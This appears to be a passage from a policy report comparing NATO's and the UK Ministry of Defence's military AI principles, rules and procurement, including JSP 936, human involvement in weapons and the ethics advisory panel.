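When Gray and Ertan wrote, NATO's own AI projects were modest: a US-led study of AI and robotics, a centre to organise the alliance's data scientists, and an advisory board on unmanned maritime systems. NATO has since gone well beyond this. In 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The software grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. NATO now has a Task Force Maven, and Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026) presents its director, Colonel Arnel David, as the officer responsible for giving the alliance an advantage in AI.

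Officers at NATO's headquarters can now work with the same software whatever their own armies use, but the purchase does not make the national systems compatible. It also relies on one company's product instead of an open standard. Buying a product is quicker than negotiating a standard among 32 countries, but it gives the supplier considerable power over what everyone else must connect to, the kind of dependence France wanted to avoid.

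NATO has also begun to help Allies buy technology. On 5 November it launched a marketplace to speed up the purchase of counter-drone equipment (NATO, 2026). Twelve days later, NATO and the US Space Force announced a Global Data Marketplace for commercial space data and services (NATO, 2026). The data marketplace is a sensible way to avoid the secrecy problem, since no government has to reveal its own data. But commercial satellite images cannot replace recordings of combat, which Allies still have the same reasons not to share.

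Joint trials have become large, and one that Portugal completed in September 2026 involved 300 unmanned systems, 60 research and development companies and representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO (2026). Engineers can use such trials to find incompatible equipment before a war, but the figures don't show how many of the systems could exchange data. On 18 November NATO (2026) released its first alliance-wide strategy for next-generation communication networks, which it considers important for AI-based command. Better networks will carry more data between Allies, but the Allies will still have to agree on what the data mean and who may see them. CSIS still counted interoperability among the main obstacles to using AI for NATO's decisions, and warned that commanders without access to shared data could act on old or irrelevant information.

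The capability gap also remains. ICDS found in November 2026 that European Allies were adopting military AI unevenly and that the United States dominated both its military use and the industry behind it. In 2025 the Allies pledged to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security, and NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* describes innovation as an important aspect of the pledge. More money will not necessarily close the gap, because 5 per cent of a small economy buys far less computing power than 5 per cent of a large one.

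Turkey shows why growing capability can make cooperation harder. In *NATO's artificial intelligence strategy and interoperability challenges*, Gormus (2024) argues that AI-based drones have increased Turkey's strategic autonomy and strengthened its regime, while raising questions about interoperability with NATO. She attributes the alliance's wider difficulties to unequal technology and differing national strategies and geopolitical interests. This supports Gray and Ertan's diagnosis but adds a political motive they mention only briefly, since a government that values its drones because they make it independent will not easily give up control of them for compatibility.

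Gray and Ertan mentioned the European Union mainly as an influence on trade and civilian innovation, but it has become another source of division. The GLOBSEC US Foundation contrasts NATO's priority, interoperability, with the EU's emphasis on sovereignty and control over critical technology. It considers "unmanaged decoupling" between the two a greater danger than open competition. According to CEPA's *NATO and the EU a depressing failure to align*, an EU defence programme with €1.5 billion in grants already requires at least 65 per cent of component costs to come from the EU or associated countries, and design authority to be in the bloc. The United States, the United Kingdom and Turkey are outside the programme's funding area, while NATO wants to keep their suppliers involved. For AI, the rule on design authority may matter more than the rule on parts, because a European manufacturer may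 not be free to alter an American model inside its product.

The EU and NATO have some common ground on principles. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* notes that an EU white paper on trustworthy AI for defence refers to NATO's six principles. By contrast, the American AI plan of July 2025 calls for "secure and reliable" systems without defining the terms. The EU's use of NATO's principles fits Ertan's idea of NATO as a place where norms develop, although referring to them in a white paper does not create a shared test.

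Companies are also forming transatlantic ties while governments argue about sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund (2026) found that the five leading American defence-technology start-ups had won six contracts with European governments and formed 17 partnerships in Europe. Their five European counterparts had won eight contracts with the US government and one with NATO's Allied Command Operations, and had formed 17 partnerships in the United States. A company that sells to several Allies has a commercial interest in a single data format and a single set of tests, and may press for them harder than any single ministry would.

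## UK defence AI policy beside the NATO principles

NATO leaves national ministries to apply its principles, and the United Kingdom has published enough of its own rules to show how one Ally does this. The UK was also one of Ertan's two main cases, so readers can test the concerns she raised against later British policy.

### What Ertan found

The UK had no military AI strategy when Gray and Ertan wrote its country profile for their 2021 report. The government's 2018 AI Sector Deal was an industrial strategy that did not mention defence. In November 2020 ministers announced a new defence agency for AI as part of a £16.5 billion funding increase, but gave few details of its scope or structure. Work on military AI was already spread across defence with no obvious centre, and Gray and Ertan thought the agency might draw on or coordinate it. They quoted a list of seven existing bodies, including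 the Royal Air Force's Rapid Capabilities Office and an AI laboratory at Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

UK defence AI projects ranged from logistics to weapons. Two companies won a contract in 2017 to forecast front-line supply needs with neural networks, and the UK and France had a $250 million programme to develop autonomous minehunters. The Brimstone missile raises harder questions because its operators assign it to an area instead of a specific target, and it selects and attacks targets there by itself.

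The Ministry nevertheless maintained that the UK had no "fully autonomous" weapons. Gray and Ertan attribute the apparent contradiction between such statements and British weapons programmes to a narrow definition of autonomy. The definition requires an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and classes a system that follows predefined rules as automated. Brimstone would presumably count as automated, so the UK could promise never to build fully autonomous weapons without giving up anything it had.

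Ertan's thesis, *Exploring the Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts*, raises concerns about technical security, procurement, military culture, the speed of war and limited awareness of AI. She drew these findings from the UK, the US and NATO together, so they don't show that the UK was doing worse than its allies.

In 2020, Ertan argued that military norms carry over into civilian life, citing drones and facial recognition. She was also studying international norms and industry frameworks as ways to discourage irresponsible military AI.

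In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence filled the gap in UK policy with two documents, the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) and a statement on ethics, safety and law, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Ertan does not appear to have published a comment on either. The analysis below is therefore a test of her earlier concerns, and she may not share its conclusions.

### Five principles beside six

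The Ministry spent more than 18 months drawing up its five ethical principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that worked on trustworthy uses of data and AI. The Ministry also consulted over 100 experts. Its principles overlap heavily with NATO's, which the Allies adopted during the same period.

| NATO principle | UK counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
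| Lawfulness | None | The UK treats existing law as the foundation for all five principles |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility | The UK adds defined means of human control throughout a system's life |
| Explainability and traceability | Understanding | The UK accepts an audit of outputs alone and does not mention traceability |
| Reliability | Reliability | NATO asks for well-defined uses, the UK for acceptable limits on performance |
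| Governability | None | The UK covers human control under responsibility but omits the ability to switch a system off |
| Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | The UK also covers unintended harm |
| None | Human-centricity | The UK requires an assessment of effects on people, including targets of attack |

The lack of a lawfulness principle makes little practical difference, because the Ministry of Defence reviews every new weapon for compliance with international law, as Additional Protocol I requires regardless of the ministry's ethical principles. The lack of a governability principle is more serious. Under the responsibility principle, the person in charge of a system should accept it only if they are satisfied that they can control it, but an officer may be satisfied with a system that nobody can stop once it has started.

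Human-centricity is the UK's most distinctive addition. It requires the Ministry to consider everyone a system affects, and wider concerns such as the environment. It can also be an argument for using more AI, since the Ministry holds that there may be a strong ethical case for a system that is demonstrably beneficial or leads to a more ethical outcome.

The Ministry of Defence claimed in its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Readout and Actions* (2023) that its principles go further than NATO's. The document is the minutes of an April 2023 meeting, and the claim appears there in brackets, without reasons. The Ministry redacted much of the rest of the discussion. The two lists of principles support the claim on harm and on the people affected, but NATO's went further on switching systems off and on traceability.

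Officials have made more modest claims at other times. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022) reports Air Vice-Marshal Al Smith telling the panel that guidance agreed in NATO and the Five Eyes set "baseline standards", and that "subtle divergencies" would remain to reflect national requirements. By November 2024 the Ministry was describing its principles as "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's, which is more accurate than "going further".

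Traceability was still unresolved in December 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the panel discussed how future doctrine could track the many small actions that different AI systems had informed, and how people had checked them. Members also suggested that an updated British policy might emphasise its compatibility with NATO's principles. That would be easier if the UK adopted the parts of NATO's list that it had left out.

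### Human involvement in weapons

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in those that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the system in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The Ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to open fire on incoming hypersonic weapons faster than a person could react.

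That exception is sensible for a ship's defences, but the Ministry does not limit it to them. The hypothetical Ally A, whose officer approves every strike, and Ally B, whose commander only sets limits in advance, could both comply with British policy. A force that uses Brimstone could too. The UK's additions to NATO's list therefore do not help settle the disagreement between the two Allies.

The campaign group Drone Wars UK criticised the Ministry's assurances as weak. The criticism is partly fair, because the Ministry itself decides what level of human involvement suits each context. It is less fair to the policy as a whole, because the Ministry did commit to opposing weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Under that commitment, it would have to oppose a weapon that chose its own targets with no human limits on where,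 when or what it attacked.

In its report *Proceed with Caution* (2023), the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, a Command Paper, did not adopt one. The Ministry of Defence had said in 2022 that it was wary of definitions because countries would struggle to agree on them and technology might overtake whatever they agreed. These are good reasons for caution in a treaty, but weaker ones for a ministry to leave the term undefined in its own policy. In 2024 the Ministry did write a working description of autonomous systems for its staff.

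The Ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021, is the main source of outside criticism within the system. Its members have included academics, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the head of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, confirms that the panel has no formal power to make decisions. When the Ministry published its 2022 policy, the panel had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject that drew the strongest outside criticism.

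In July 2022 the panel's members broadly preferred to remain an informal "community of expertise", to protect their independence. They also noted that they would have to declare interests in companies they were associated with if they had formal policy-making powers. This is a poor argument for informality, because outsiders would have more reason to trust the panel's independence if they knew about those interests. The panel has also met less often than its task requires. It held its tenth meeting in February 2025 and its eleventh that December, and members asked for more frequent meetings.

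### The rules of 2024

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, turned the Ministry's principles into instructions in November 2024. The UK has gone further than NATO here, because the Allies' commitment is a political promise between governments, whereas JSP 936 applies to all Ministry staff, from researchers and buyers to the people who use the equipment. In the written answer *Defence* (2025), the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that "all AI use cases" had to address safety, ethics and law. That is nearly right, but the rules exempt search engines, predictive text and low-risk office software.

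Project teams must assess the ethical risks of each use of AI and give it an overall rating. The most serious cases go to the Ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Major risks go to a department-wide committee, and individual organisations deal with the rest. Teams base the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A dangerous system can therefore receive less senior scrutiny because its developers are confident in their safeguards, even though overconfidence is one of the errors that reviewers should catch.

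The Ministry also partly addressed the omission on governability. If an AI system poses unacceptable ethical risks, staff must safely halt its development or deployment, and they must withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. NATO's principle also requires systems to be designed so that people can switch them off.

Of Ertan's concerns, UK policy covers the technical ones most thoroughly. Teams must look for security threats, and the Ministry advises them to include suppliers and data sources. They must record where data came from, keep separate data for training and verification, and tell the person responsible for the risk about every known weakness that remains. A team that follows these rules has a much better chance of noticing poisoned data, though probably not when an enemy poisons it by behaving deceptively in front of a working sensor.

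It is less clear which older systems the rules cover. The Ministry's diagram of AI techniques includes expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, but elsewhere the Ministry gives propositional logic as an example of a "non-AI" approach. It leaves staff to judge borderline cases. Existing systems should comply "in so far as is possible", so people could still disagree about how the rules apply to a weapon such as Brimstone.

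The most important rules for cooperation with allies cover AI that crosses borders. Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When the UK uses foreign AI, these officers "must" satisfy themselves that it meets British policy. When the UK shares its own AI, they "should" satisfy themselves "as far as possible" that the recipient will use it in line with that policy. The weaker requirement for sharing is realistic, because a British official can refuse to buy a system but has little control over a foreign army that already has one. It also means the UK accepts some risk that an ally will use British software in ways that British forces could not.

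The rules also complicate Ertan's argument about civilian precedents. The Ministry tells its programmes to adopt civil standards where possible and to consult military standards for specifically military needs. It also requires extra tests when it buys civilian robots that contain AI, because their designers may have assumed a harmless environment. In these cases, norms and technology move from civilian life into the armed forces. Ertan's examples show that they can also move the other way, but for AI that companies develop first, decisions about civilian products may affect soldiers more than military decisions affect civilians.

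### People, contracts and speed

The Ministry of Defence described the rules as an "ideal end state", and a year later it was still some way from reaching it. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of reports from the new senior officers, the Ministry admits that implementation is "at a formative stage". Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had appointed an officer. This is an improvement on the scattered arrangements that Gray and Ertan described, because each organisation now has a named person to answer for its use of AI.

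All of those officers reported a shortage of qualified staff, which the Ministry calls their most significant challenge. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but a sizeable minority had not. Officers also reported a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms, and some organisations lacked the experience to judge what suppliers were offering. Ertan's organisational concerns about procurement and awareness therefore still applied three years after her thesis. The evidence is fairly strong, since a ministry assessing itself has little reason to exaggerate its failings.

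Suppliers have since received further guidance, which, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, takes them through the Ministry's checks step by step and includes requests for evidence about a whole system as well as the model inside it. This should make contracts easier to write, but the Ministry will still need people who can judge the evidence.

British policy has made the least progress on the concern about speed. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 committed the UK to a "NATO First" policy and to more autonomous systems. It also called for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The British Army's ASGARD programme, tried out in Estonia in 2025, similarly aims to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Members of the ethics panel called the review a "missed opportunity" because it did not sufficiently recognise the Ministry's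 responsibility for shaping norms and law on military AI. Ertan had called that task urgent in 2020.

Software of this kind falls within JSP 936, which covers both object recognition and decision support. The Ministry gives special attention to AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks. Where AI advises an operator, the Ministry recommends, but does not require, that staff identify alternative sources of information. This is a useful safeguard against excessive trust, but an operator with seconds to decide may have no time to consult a second source.

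Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented his 2025 paper on targeting software to the ethics panel. He argued that a false identification leads to harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so safeguards should concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what the software tells them. Panel members added that human judgement may gradually become less central if armed forces redesign legal and ethical checks around the needs of machines, even though a person still approves each decision. Counting the humans involved cannot rule out this risk, which is close to Ertan's worry that people will lose the time to intervene.

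In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence's leaders made speed an explicit goal in a letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to work on intelligence analysis, electronic warfare, automated planning and swarms of uncrewed vehicles. They also promised a new strategic approach to AI and asked staff to move away from "scepticism and occasional use". They were writing about everyday work, where more enthusiasm may do little harm, but they did not distinguish it from targeting, where scepticism about the system's output is a safeguard.

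The leaders also said they still had to develop a "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI", four years after *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* was published. They may have meant a revision, because the Ministry had told the ethics panel in December 2025 that it wanted to reaffirm its principles and strengthen the policy around them. JSP 936 was also due for review by November 2026.

The letter also sets out a plan to seek the US government's help in getting access to the most advanced American models, and to make such models available at every level of secrecy as soon as possible. Under JSP 936, a British officer must first be satisfied that each model meets UK policy. The Ministry intends to explore with the UK's AI Security Institute how to evaluate any model quickly for any task, which could give that officer the evidence to refuse one. Refusing would still be difficult, because the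 Ministry's leaders are pressing for faster adoption and there are few qualified staff to support the decision.
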